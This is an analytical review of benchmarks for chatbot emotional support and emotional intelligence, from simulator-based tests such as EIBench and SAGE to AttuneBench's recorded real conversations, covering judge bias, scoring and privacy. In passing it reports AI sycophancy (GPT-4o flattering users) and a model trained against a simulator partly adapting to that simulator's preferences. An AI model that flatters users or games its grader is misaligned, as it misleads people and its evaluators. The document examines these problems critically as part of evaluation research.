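Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models with Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, as the simulator, then repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the team works for Alibaba. They also had 42 people play the users' parts. Each person chatted with two unnamed models side by side and chose the better one, which produced 4,416 comparisons. These are the results for seven of the models:

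| Model | Support | Charm | Repair | Defence | Average (Qwen3-Max) | Average (DeepSeek) | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +56.5 | +43.8 | +17.9 | −14.6 | +23.0 | +24.0 | 4th |
| GPT-5.4 | +49.0 | +41.5 | +14.5 | −9.5 | +21.4 | +22.7 | 3rd |
| Qwen3-Max | +45.7 | +32.0 | +14.1 | −2.4 | +20.6 | +14.8 | 8th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +39.3 | +31.3 | +18.6 | −2.5 | +20.0 | +21.5 | 1st |
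| Kimi K2.6 | +42.1 | +37.3 | +17.6 | −8.8 | +19.8 | +21.9 | 10th |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +32.4 | +28.0 | +12.2 | −7.8 | +14.4 | +23.3 | 9th |
| Qwen3-8B | −43.3 | +14.6 | −35.9 | −21.4 | −22.4 | −23.7 | 15th |

All 15 models scored below zero on Defence, so the simulated users ended those conversations in a worse state than when they began. Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models are weak at keeping a boundary under pressure. In the dialogues they sampled, some models repeated the rule coldly, and others wrote long, polite replies that avoided the complaint.

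That may be right, but the design could also push these scores below zero. Under her description, Lin cannot soften in the first three or four turns, up to half of the conversation, whatever Wei writes. The study also has no human score for comparison, and a real customer who is refused a refund may well leave angrier than she arrived, however skilfully the clerk behaves.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts anger and trust but not whether the model kept the boundary. If Wei agreed to drop Sam from the weekend plan, Lin would get what she wanted. The simulator has only Lin's description, so it would probably not lower Wei's score. Anyone who uses a score like this for a customer service chatbot should separately count how often the chatbot gives in.

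The human and simulated rankings have a rank correlation of 0.82, excluding Qwen3-Max's score for itself, but much of this comes from the weak models at the bottom, which are low in both rankings. Among the eight highest-scoring models other than Qwen3-Max, the published figures give a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.2 when Qwen3-Max is the simulator and about 0 when DeepSeek is. The two simulators' rankings of these eight models still have a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

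Eight models is a small group, but some of the disagreements between the model judge and human raters are large. Qwen3-Max gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 almost the same score, 20.0 and 19.8, while the human ratings imply that people would prefer Gemini in about 69% of direct comparisons. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", while Kimi sometimes wrote out its inner thoughts mid-reply, which several people found unnatural.

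### Training a model against the simulator

A simulator can also train a model, because it gives feedback after every reply. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, play each training scenario eight times, and reinforced its behaviour in the conversations that ended better than the average of the eight.

A final score doesn't show which reply helped, so they also used the changes in anger and trust after each reply. A reply that lowers anger by 6 points and raises trust by 4 earns (0.06 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.05. If the average reply in that conversation earned 0.02, this one gets 0.03 extra credit, and a reply that earned only 0.01 loses 0.01. These adjustments add up to zero within a conversation, so they shift credit between replies without increasing the weight of the whole conversation. A model trained without feedback on individual replies reached only −4.9.

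| Model | Qwen3-Max as simulator | DeepSeek as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 → +22.4 | −23.7 → +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 → +28.7 | +5.8 → +18.9 |

The larger model gained 25.3 points with the simulator it had trained against, but only 13.1 with the unfamiliar one. It beat all 15 models with the first simulator but scored below seven of them with the second. Roughly half of its improvement therefore came from adapting to Qwen3-Max's preferences.

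The other half may be a real gain in skill. In one example, a customer asks for a refund 35 days after buying something with a 14-day refund limit. The untrained 8B model keeps repeating the limit. The trained one asks what stopped working, then offers credit for the unused time. That is a better conversation, provided the company allows such credit. But the human comparisons covered only the original 15 models, so they don't show whether people would prefer the trained ones.

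### Hidden intentions and long conversations

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, an earlier test of the same type. Its simulated user has a personality, a problem, a stated goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. After each reply, the simulator updates the user's mood, generates the user's inner thoughts and then writes the next message. The score is the user's mood at the end of the conversation.

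Across 100 scenarios, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 79.9 and the August 2024 version scored 31.8. But a test that measures only whether the simulated user feels better can't distinguish support from flattery, and GPT-4o was notorious for flattering users.

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between these scores and ratings on an established questionnaire about helping relationships. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user, generated the user's thoughts and then filled in the questionnaire based on those thoughts, so the correlation mainly shows that the model's outputs are consistent with each other and does not independently confirm the scores.

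In their other, more useful check, four people read 100 excerpts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. So the simulator predicts the direction of a mood change about as well as an outside reader can, though the score also depends on the size of each change.

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests whether a chatbot can support someone over a longer conversation. GPT-4o plays the user for 40 turns, and the test introduces upsetting events as they talk. For example, a user who regrets past choices might meet more successful relatives at a family gathering. The chatbot isn't told about the event and has to infer it from the user's next message. The full collection has 328 situations and 1,152 events.

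A separate model rates the user's mood after each turn, and three measures summarise the ratings:

- The first is the average mood over the whole conversation.
- The second adds credit for moves upwards and subtracts it for moves downwards, with extra weight for lifting someone out of a low mood.
- The third compares the average mood before a turn with the average after it.

The second measure shows differences that an average hides. On a five-point scale, a user whose mood goes 2, 3, 4, 5 and one whose mood goes 5, 2, 5, 2 both average 3.5. The first user improves steadily, while the second user's ups and downs cancel out and add nothing to the score.

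Kimi K2 had the highest average in English (49.0), just ahead of GPT-4o (48.9). A model from GPT-4o's own family simulated the user. Models built for role-play did no better than general ones. Three experts labelled the moods in nearly 2,000 existing dialogues, and the mood-rating model matched their labels about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. This agreement supports the mood ratings, especially in English, but doesn't show that the simulated user was realistic.

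A rising mood is also a questionable goal. A man who has avoided talking about his father's death may feel worse for ten turns when he finally does, and a chatbot that changed the subject to his holiday plans would score higher.

### Tests with spoken conversations

People often convey feelings by tone of voice, so several teams have built spoken versions of these tests. In *Multi-Bench* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 writes the simulated user's lines, another model chooses a fitting emotion, and a speech synthesiser reads each line aloud in the style of one of 38 recorded emotional samples. The tested system answers in speech, for up to ten turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades how each reply sounds, and DeepSeek-R1 grades the text of the whole conversation.

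GPT-4o scored highest of six systems for its individual replies, with 3.73 out of 5, and Step Audio 2 came second with 3.51. The work took place at StepFun, which makes Step Audio 2 and the synthesiser. Ten human raters produced a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.885, which is about what you get when two pairs of adjacent systems swap places in a ranking of six.

*EmoS* (2026) reports that model judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often overrate spoken replies that make sense on paper but have the wrong tone, because they rely too much on the transcript. This result may be biased, since it supports the paper's case for its own specialised judge.

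The systems being tested seem to have the same weakness. *SpeechEQ* (2026) uses 2,265 dialogues covering 15 aspects of emotional intelligence and finds that voice models rely on the words and lose track of earlier context. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), four commercial voice systems ended calls with people who were crying but insisting that nothing was wrong. A judge that also relies mainly on the words could give the systems' polite goodbyes full marks.

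Synthetic voices may hide such problems. *HumDial-EIBench* (2026) points out that most multi-turn spoken tests use only synthesised speech, and uses recordings of people instead. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) also uses human recordings, on the grounds that synthesised voices lack natural variation in accent and rhythm.

### EQ-Bench 3, EQ-Bench 4 and the meaning of an Elo gap

Some tests use a model as the judge but barely simulate a user. EQ-Bench 3, the 2025 successor to Paech's original test, in which models rated characters' emotions, has 45 scenarios, most of them scripts with three prewritten messages. In the role-plays, the tested model first explains what it and the other person are thinking and feeling, then replies. In other tasks, it analyses a transcript.

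In EQ-Bench 3, a model judge, by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can grade transcripts in two ways. It can score each one against a list of criteria, which costs about $1.50 per run, or compare two models' transcripts, which costs $10 to $20. According to the benchmark's documentation, comparisons are much better at separating strong models. The judge uses eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the reply validates or challenges the person as the scene requires. EQ-Bench 4 uses synthetic personas and also relies on pairwise comparisons.

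These comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are easy to overinterpret. On the usual scale, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is:

share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

If two models have ratings of 1364.9 and 1339.5, the 25.4-point gap means the judge should prefer the first in about 54% of comparisons. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a gap of 400 to 91%.

The formula works only if the ratings use the 400-point scale. EQ-Bench 3 reports both raw and normalised ratings, and if normalising had doubled the distances between models, a gap of 25.4 would mean a win rate of only 52%. In an example from the documentation, each rating has a margin of error of about plus or minus 35 points, so a gap of 25 could easily be noise. A "win" also means that one judge preferred the transcript, which doesn't show how many users would.

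### Whether simulated users behave like people

The simulator-based tests all include some human check, but the checks cover different things.

| Test | Who plays the user | Who grades | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | DeepSeek-V3 | The same model | Whether the mood should rise or fall |
| EIBench | Qwen3-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The same model | Which chatbot they preferred when playing the user |
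| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | A mood-rating model | Moods in other dialogues |
| Multi-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.1 with a synthetic voice | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | The ranking of the systems |

None of these compares the simulated user's messages with what a real person in that situation wrote. The people in the EIBench study came closest to real users, but they were also playing a role from a written description.

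Lin holds back what Sam said at dinner until Wei asks, and a SAGE character has a definite hidden intention, so the right question reveals a fixed answer. But a real person may not know what they want, or may answer a good question with "I don't know". Without rules about when to disclose things, a simulator would probably disclose too much too soon, as the generated characters did in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

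How much a simulated user resists also depends on the designer's instructions. Zhu and colleagues tell the simulator not to accept apologies quickly and to give less credit when a chatbot repeats a strategy, presumably because a language model would otherwise respond too favorably. They are guessing how stubborn a real person would be, which is an empirical question.

The simulator also checks each reply unusually carefully, looking for lecturing, excessive length and phrases typical of AI before it writes its next message. A tired person may skim the reply, take a joke badly or respond only to the first sentence, and a chatbot has to handle that too.

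Perhaps the biggest difference between simulated and real users is when they leave. EIBench's simulator continues by default and stops only when the problem is settled or only pleasantries remain. Under these rules, Lin can't close the app if she feels dismissed after the second reply. In Tan and colleagues' test, the user stays for all 40 turns, however bad the replies are.

These differences may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 resisted sycophancy much better in Anthropic's simulated conversations than when it continued real ones.

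Designers can check how much their results depend on the simulator by running the same test with several. Huang and colleagues tried user models from three companies, and GPT-5 scored worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice with all three. The drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points on a ten-point scale, so the direction of the change was more reliable than its size.

Swapping simulators won't reveal habits that they all share. To find those, a designer could give the simulator the openings of real conversations, with the participants' consent, and compare how soon the simulated users and the real people disclose something, object or leave.

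### How far to trust model judges

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a 2026 project led from MIT. A model judge looked for 809 kinds of behaviour, some good for users and some bad, with six conversations per behaviour for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the undesirable ones only 53.1% of the time. Emotional support was one of their common strengths.

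In a sample of the judge's verdicts reviewed by experts, the majority of the experts agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time. The kappa of 0.667 implies that chance agreement would be about 50%, so the judge is far better than guessing, but it still contradicts the experts in one case out of six. At that rate, about one of the six verdicts on each model for a given behaviour would be wrong, so a model's overall total is more reliable than its score on any single behaviour.

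The effect of a judge's errors on a ranking depends on the type of error. Random errors will make differences between models look about a third smaller than they are, but the ranking will tend to stay the same. If the judge tends to score a particular style too leniently, it can make equally good models appear different.

We have reason to expect the second type, because judges and the models they grade learn from much of the same text, and developers train both to produce replies that people rate highly. A judge may therefore give higher scores to replies with the same polished, validating tone as its own. In EIBench, people preferred Gemini to Kimi, which suggests that such judges can miss things people care about.

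A model judge may favour its own replies. On EIBench, Qwen3-Max ranked itself 3rd and DeepSeek 10th, while DeepSeek ranked itself 2nd and Qwen3-Max 11th. Zhu and colleagues call this self-bias, and they are probably right, since the human ranking put both models in the middle. But MiniMax-M2.5, which belongs to neither model's family, also scored 9.2 points higher when DeepSeek was the judge than when Qwen3-Max was, slightly more than DeepSeek's own gain of 8.9. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn that some apparent self-preference arises because a judge is unreliable on questions it would get wrong itself, whoever wrote the answers.

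A model judge's verdict can depend more on the order of the replies than on their content. RP-Bench, a community test of role-play, had a model judge repeat 168 comparisons with the two replies swapped, and its verdict changed in 64% of them, compared with about 50% expected from random choices. The model judges' rankings also had a slightly negative correlation with the votes of 338 people. RP-Bench is a small hobby project about entertainment, so these figures may not apply to emotional support, but judging every pair in both orders is an easy precaution.

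*Introducing AttuneBench* compares model judges with participants in real conversations and reports that 5 of 11 models tended to rank replies in the opposite order to people's preferences.

Huang and colleagues argue that matching human raters is the wrong standard in any case, because people agree too little with one another about the quality of supportive conversations (a correlation of around 0.45). They propose to certify a test in three other ways:

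- Judges from different companies should rank the models similarly.
- A finding should reappear when other judges repeat the test.
- The test should put older and newer models in an order that is already known from other evidence.

Their results are a good reason to use several judges. When one judge graded the same conversation twice, its scores differed by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while scores from different judges differed by about 1.4. Rerunning a single judge therefore measures only a small part of the uncertainty.

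The method also revealed a 2.44-point drop in the score for holding back advice from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The overall average would have hidden this drop because it fell by only 0.32. Instructing GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score by 3.46, so the model could hold back but didn't do so by default. This fits GPT-5's advice-heavy reply about the anniversary dinner in FACET.

But replication can't fully replace people. Judges with the same blind spot will confirm one another's mistakes. This may have happened in EIBench, where the two simulators agreed about the top eight models and people did not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't replace a human trial with the same criteria. On real support conversations, their judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.4, or 0.15 on a stricter measure.

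And even where outside raters disagree, designers can still compare a judge with the participant's own report.

### The case for simulation

Like vignettes, simulated users let developers test dangerous situations, and they extend such tests to whole conversations. It would be unethical to let an untested chatbot talk to a suicidal teenager to find out whether it makes things worse, but developers can use a simulated teenager to look for dangerous replies before release. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that most evidence on how chatbots affect people emerges only after the harm, and that developers need a way to anticipate it.

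A simulation doesn't have to be perfectly realistic to reveal faults. If a chatbot describes methods of self-harm to a simulated boy, its developer has found a fault that needs fixing, even if a real boy would have phrased his messages differently. A good result is weaker evidence, because real users may do things the simulated ones never tried.

Simulation also gives testers some of the control that vignettes offer. Tan and colleagues can deliver the same bad news to each chatbot's simulated user, and a tester can rerun Lin's scenario with Sam's mother in good health to see whether Wei's replies change. Human role-players would bring their own moods and biases, and few would stay in character for 40 turns with each of 18 models.

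Training needs even more conversation. Zhu and colleagues' smaller model required about 256,000 simulated replies, which took a little over a day. A person writing one reply a minute without a break would have needed about six months.

A simulator can rule out a model like Qwen3-8B, which both it and people ranked last. Simulators are least reliable at separating strong models with similar scores. When one puts two such models within a point of each other, as with Gemini and Kimi, a few hundred comparisons by real users are a better way to choose between them.

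## Building a test from real conversations

A designer can record real people talking to chatbots, then ask them what they felt and wanted, rather than simulate users. AttuneBench, which Pareto AI and Thoughtful Lab published in May 2026, works this way. They also released the questions, transcripts and detailed results, so outsiders can follow the procedure and look for weak points.

### Recording and labelling 200 conversations

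Eleven people produced all 200 conversations. They were native English speakers in the United States, and they earned $20 an hour plus $50 for every ten conversations that the designers accepted. Each conversation went roughly like this:

1. The participant receives one of 50 topics at random, such as debt, siblings, breakups or sleep.
2. They rate their mood.
3. They talk to a chatbot for at least five turns, drawing on their own experience, without knowing which of eight models it is.
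4. They rate their mood again.
5. They go back through the transcript and label every turn.
6. They answer questions about the whole conversation, including what they were looking for and how well the replies fitted.

The mood ratings use the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire that David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published in 1988. It lists ten positive words, such as interested, proud and determined, and ten negative ones, such as upset, guilty and nervous. AttuneBench's participants rated each word from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), so the total for each set ranges from 10 to 70.

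PANAS keeps the two totals separate because people can feel good and bad at once, for instance excited and afraid before a wedding. The designers counted a change of 5 points in either total as a shift in mood. By that standard, participants finished 71 conversations in a more positive mood, 40 in a more negative one, and 11 feeling both more positive and more negative. In the other 78, their mood stayed about the same.

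The same 20 words serve as emotion labels for the individual turns, but the list fits this purpose poorly because it has no word for sad, lonely, relieved or calm. The man who felt relieved when his father died would have to choose another label or leave the turn unlabelled.

There are 35 yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether the reply asked a follow-up question, made a moral judgement or repeated earlier advice. A language model suggests which ones apply to a given turn, and the participant can change the selection. They then answer each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred. This may be the most useful idea in the design, because others can see that the chatbot gave advice, but only the participant knows whether they wanted it.

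Each turn also has three versions of the reply: the chatbot's original, an alternative written by a language model, and a version the participant edited into the reply they would have liked. The participant then compares the versions in pairs on four questions, which vary from turn to turn. For example, they might choose the reply that showed a better understanding of how they felt, or the one that avoided pushing too hard.

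Collecting and labeling these conversations takes a lot of work. *Introducing AttuneBench* reports more than 50,000 annotations, or about 250 per conversation. The designers expected each conversation to take 30 to 90 minutes, including labeling. At an hour each, paying participants for all 200 would cost about $5,000, which is little for a company. But the work limited the length of the conversations, because participants preferred short ones. Of the 200, 162 had five or six turns, and the longest had 11.

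### What the tested model predicts

At each turn of the transcript, the tested model drafts its own reply before seeing the recorded one, then predicts the participant's labels.

In this invented example, a woman writes that her manager has given her presentation to a colleague, and the chatbot in the transcript answers with five tips for being assertive.

| What the participant recorded | What the tested model predicted | Result |
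|---|---|---|
| She felt upset | Upset and hostile | F1 of 0.67 |
| The reply didn't ask a follow-up question | It didn't | Correct |
| She would have liked a question | She wouldn't | Wrong |
| Her edited version was best, then the alternative, then the original | The alternative, then her version, then the original | Two of three pairs correct |

The F1 score of 0.67 combines a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.5. A second emotion score gives partial credit for a near miss, such as "afraid" instead of "nervous", based on how close the two emotions are in valence and activation.

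The designers also use a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how well the model orders the three versions. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that gives (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A perfect ordering scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0.

After the last turn, the model predicts the participant's final mood, their goals for the conversation and how well they thought the replies fitted. It also predicts how the participant rated the chatbot in the recorded conversation on the four branches of emotional intelligence.

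None of these scores involve a model judge. Mistral Large grades the drafts, but those grades are separate from the main result. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* warns that Mistral Large is also one of the models tested and may be biased, although it ranked its own drafts eighth out of 11.

The test is also affordable to run. At early 2026 prices, testing a model on all 200 conversations cost between about $8 for Qwen 2.5 72B and $324 for Claude Opus 4.7.

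### How the composite score works

AttuneBench combines its main measures into a composite score out of 100. Emotion tracking counts for 24 points, evaluation of the replies for 49 and the conversation as a whole for 27. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest composite, 54.3, made up approximately as follows:

| Measure | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact emotion matches (F1) | 0.138 | 12 | 1.7 |
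| Emotion matches with partial credit | 0.250 | 12 | 3.0 |
| What the reply did | 0.844 | 12 | 10.1 |
| What the participant wanted it to do | 0.774 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Which version the participant preferred | 0.637 | 25 | 15.9 |
| The conversation as a whole | about 0.53 | 27 | 14.3 |
| Total | | 100 | 54.3 |

The weights within each part are inferred, but those in the table reproduce the published turn-by-turn scores of all 11 models to within 0.1 points. Preference accuracy therefore seems to count about twice as much as any other turn-by-turn measure. If the three evaluation measures counted equally, their part would be worth (0.844 + 0.774 + 0.637) ÷ 3, or 0.752. With an emotion score of (0.138 + 0.250) ÷ 2, or 0.194, the conversation as a whole would score about 0.47, but AttuneBench's *Analysis* lists 53.5%.

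The whole-conversation score is also lower than the average of its components. AttuneBench's *Compare Models* lists Opus 4.6 at 90.8% for predicting final mood, 76.3% for the four branches, 61.0% for goals and 45.5% for fit, which average 68%. The composite must therefore use stricter versions of some of these measures. AttuneBench does have a stricter mood measure, which corrects for a model's tendency to guess too high or too low across all conversations.

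No model earns as many as 5 of the 24 possible points for emotion tracking, and the best and worst models on this part are only about 0.6 points apart. The gap for preference accuracy is about 4.9 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest composite scores. So although AttuneBench is a test of emotional intelligence, a model's ability to name what the participant felt has almost no effect on its rank.

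A model with no skill would get about half of the 49 evaluation points by answering the yes-or-no questions and choosing between replies at random. It would probably get more by always giving the more common answer to each question, since few replies make a moral judgement or mention an emergency. A designer who copies this format should publish the score for that second strategy, because 84% accuracy is impressive only if that score is much lower.

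### What the 11 models got right and wrong

The composites run from 50.1 to 54.3, so at first sight the models look nearly equal. The separate measures vary more. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | Composite | Emotion matches with partial credit | What the participant wanted | Preference accuracy | Ordering of the versions (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.250 | 0.774 | 0.637 | +0.301 |
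| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.261 | 0.821 | 0.538 | +0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.255 | 0.767 | 0.646 | +0.338 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.278 | 0.818 | 0.503 | −0.015 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.257 | 0.817 | 0.450 | −0.127 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.227 | 0.827 | 0.517 | +0.029 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 0.265 | 0.799 | 0.470 | −0.135 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.269 | 0.779 | 0.461 | −0.125 |

Preference accuracy ranges from 0.450 to 0.646. Each question compares two replies, so chance must be about 50%, as the leaderboard states, rather than the 33.3% given on the *Analysis* page. Three models scored below chance.

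Five models had a negative tau, meaning they tended to rank replies against participants' preferences. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030), tau was so close to zero that their rankings are better described as unrelated to those preferences than as reversed. The other three were around −0.13, which is still small but suggests a slight preference for replies that people liked less.

The models were 3.0 to 7.6 points better at describing what a reply had done than at identifying what the participant had wanted. This gap is to be expected, because what a reply does is mostly visible in the text. A gap in the other direction would have been a reason to doubt the labels.

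On exact emotion matches, all models but Qwen scored between 0.133 and 0.141, and the *Analysis* page reports that the differences between models were not statistically significant. The labels may partly explain the low scores. Participants attached only 169 emotion tags to the 200 opening turns, so at least 31 turns had no tag. If a model loses marks whenever it names an emotion on an untagged turn, both missing tags and its own mistakes lower its score.

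#### Are these separate skills?

The designers conclude that emotional intelligence in chatbots consists of several largely independent abilities. Their strongest example is Opus 4.7, which was the best model at choosing the reply a participant preferred but the worst at predicting which behaviours they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at identifying participants' goals, at 71%, while its successor, GPT-5.5, was the worst, at 52%.

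The correlation between preference accuracy and predicting wanted behaviour was about −0.10 across all conversations and −0.36 across the 11 models. The first is almost zero, and the second could easily arise by chance with only 11 models, so neither shows that being good at one makes a model bad at the other.

The measures would also look "largely independent" if they were unreliable, because random scores don't correlate with each other. In favour of the designers' view, preference accuracy ranked the models fairly similarly whichever chatbot the participant had originally talked to, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. That measure, at least, reflects something consistent about the models. The case for the emotion scores is weaker because they barely distinguish the models.

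The composite score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a chatbot. The results in the table are a reason to prefer an Opus model for predicting which of several drafted replies a customer will like, but not for noticing distress.

#### Participants with a diagnosis

The most worrying result is that all 11 models tracked emotions less accurately for people who reported a mental health diagnosis, a category in which AttuneBench includes autism and ADHD. With partial credit for near misses, the average score was 0.310 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. *Introducing AttuneBench* points out that misreading people with a diagnosis could carry the most risk.

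Agreement among the eleven models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all read the same transcripts. The comparison is between only six people without a diagnosis and five with one. Judging by how many conversations each participant contributed, one person must have supplied at least 37 of the 93 conversations in the second group. If that person used the emotion words unusually, every model would look worse at reading people with a diagnosis.

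The choice of words could matter too. The designers suggest that PANAS may be less suited to how these participants express emotion. The composite also differs slightly in the opposite direction, at 52.8 for participants with a diagnosis and 51.9 for those without. A study with many more people is needed before the 35% drop can be treated as a fact about chatbots and mental illness.

#### Later turns and longer conversations

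Accuracy about what the replies had done fell from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last. The decline appeared in nine of the 11 models and is statistically significant when their results are pooled. No individual model's decline was significant after correction for the number of tests, so these results are not enough to conclude that any particular model gets worse.

The designers suspect that the topic drifts or the conversation becomes more ambiguous. The questions about each reply may also change. For example, the question of whether a reply corrected an earlier assumption can only come up once there is an earlier assumption, and answering it takes more reading than checking whether the reply asked a question.

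Conversations of more than six turns were no harder than shorter ones, with composite scores differing by at most 1.3 points. But only 38 conversations were that long, and even those were short compared with the ones in which people come to harm. AttuneBench therefore doesn't measure whether a model loses track of someone after 50 turns.

Scores varied modestly by topic. Romantic relationships had the lowest average composite score (49.7, compared with 53.3 for politics) and were the worst topic for 10 of the 11 models. Participants may have been more guarded on this topic, or their preferences may have been harder to guess.

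### How well people do at the same task

A score of 0.64 is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. The three annotators in AttuneBench's pilot read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' answers.

| Measure | Three annotators | Average of the 11 models | Best model in each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 0.50, 0.63 and 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
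| What the participant wanted | 0.74, 0.80 and 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The last column overstates the models' performance because it uses the best model for each conversation, chosen after the fact, and nobody could know in advance which model that would be. Two of the annotators predicted preferences better than the average model did, but they were no better at predicting what the participant wanted a reply to do.

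The annotators also disagreed with one another about which reply the participant would prefer (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23). A panel's labels, like those of other outsiders, would have produced a different answer key from the participant's own.

The human annotators scored only 0.07 to 0.19 at naming the participants' goals, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 on the full set. It would be surprising if people were that much worse than a chatbot at telling whether someone wants to vent. The designers think the annotators may have ticked too few options, in which case their scores mostly reflect how they filled in the form.

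The pilot also accidentally tested whether a participant would give the same labels twice. One of the three annotators turned out to be the participant in one of the seven conversations, and was trying to reproduce labels they had given weeks earlier. They matched about 80% of their earlier answers about what they had wanted, but only 60% of their preferences between replies. They also gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had met their needs.

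One conversation labeled by one person isn't enough to establish a rate. But if 60% were typical, Opus 4.7's accuracy of 0.646 would be about as good as anyone could expect. Every participant could have relabeled one old conversation, which would have added only 11 short sessions to the project.

### Limits of replaying a conversation

In a recorded conversation, the participant is responding to the original chatbot, not the model being tested. AttuneBench's *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?* quotes a participant who asked, "Can we please discuss this from a psychological angle?", and added that the chatbot hadn't guided them well so far. A tested model can score points for predicting that frustration, even though the participant might have sent the message earlier to a worse chatbot or never sent it to a better one.

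The labels for what participants wanted also depend on what the recorded chatbot said. The woman who received five tips on assertiveness says she wanted a question. If the first reply had asked what her manager said, she might have welcomed a tip in the second. She never had the chance to form that preference, so it can't be recovered from the recording.

Most of the recorded replies also came from one small model. The designers connected participants to eight chatbots at random, but 119 of the 200 conversations were with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, so participants' wishes are partly complaints about how that model replies. If newer chatbots make different mistakes, such as agreeing too warmly or remembering too much, the recordings may contain few examples of those mistakes.

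The preference measure also has a problem because the participant helped write one of the three versions, and people usually like a reply they have just edited to suit themselves. A model could therefore score well by spotting the edited version, perhaps from its plainer wording, without understanding what the person needed. This would fit the result for Opus 4.6, which came second on preference accuracy and was the only model that slightly favoured the human-edited replies over its own drafts. But Opus 4.7 came first without favouring them, so this can't be the whole explanation. A designer could test for this by having someone else rewrite the participant's version in a different style before the models see it.

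### Who took part, and why

Conversations with real participants can still differ from ordinary chatbot use. AttuneBench's participants belonged to Pareto's annotation team, so they were used to labelling chatbot replies. They discussed topics assigned from a list of 50, and 42 of the conversations were about hobbies or entertainment. One participant completed 50 conversations, enough to cover the whole list. Someone assigned to discuss insomnia is in a different position from someone who opens a chatbot at 3 a.m. because they can't sleep.

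Some participants told the designers that they had described past events as if they were happening now, so their labels may describe remembered feelings, which can be inaccurate.

Three people supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so the results depend heavily on their preferences. To check how much this affected the rankings, the designers ranked the models separately for each participant. An Opus model came first on preference accuracy for seven of the 11 participants, and most of the other four had contributed ten conversations or fewer. The Opus models' lead is therefore probably not due to one participant, though 11 people is still a small sample for judging what users want.

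Pareto AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it gains if they decide that good tests need real participants. The public transcripts reduce the concern about bias because sceptics can recalculate the scores, but they don't address possible bias in what the company and its partner chose to measure.

The designers say that a high score shows only that a model accurately predicted preferences in 200 sampled conversations, and that nobody should use it to approve a model for clinical or other safety-critical work. Reiter (2025), in *I want a benchmark for emotional upset*, argues more generally that no benchmark can measure real-world impact, which has to be measured directly, but that a benchmark can assess abilities that matter in practice. A replay test fits that description well. A developer can use it to find where a model misjudged what a person wanted, then read the transcript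 to see how.

### Consent and privacy

Participants in AttuneBench talked about their families, health, religion and money. They agreed to take part, and could withdraw at any time or ask for a different topic. AttuneBench removed names, contact details, exact ages and any location more precise than the country, then published the full transcripts with anonymised demographic details and summaries of the psychological questionnaires.

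Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. The dataset links up to 50 conversations to the same person, and a sister or former partner might need only two or three to recognise who is speaking. For example, the AttuneBench website prints a participant's worries about a relationship beside the words "Diagnosed anxiety", then adds another remark from the same participant, so a friend who recognised the story would also learn the diagnosis.

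The consent statement promised that any results shared publicly would be anonymous, but it didn't mention that anyone could download the conversations. The right to withdraw also protects participants less after publication, because the designers can't delete copies of a transcript that other people have downloaded. The partners, parents and colleagues described in the conversations never gave consent.

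Careful consent makes conversations less realistic, because people who know that researchers will read their words may leave out the most painful part. The designers accept that some of their participants probably did. This problem may tempt researchers to use people who haven't agreed to be in a study.

DateBench, a test from November 2026, involved dating-app users who had not opted in. People who don't know they are in a test can't hold back because of it, so their conversations may be closer to everyday life than AttuneBench's. But unlike AttuneBench's participants, they can't choose whether to take part, even though dating-app conversations may reveal their sexuality, their loneliness or where they live.

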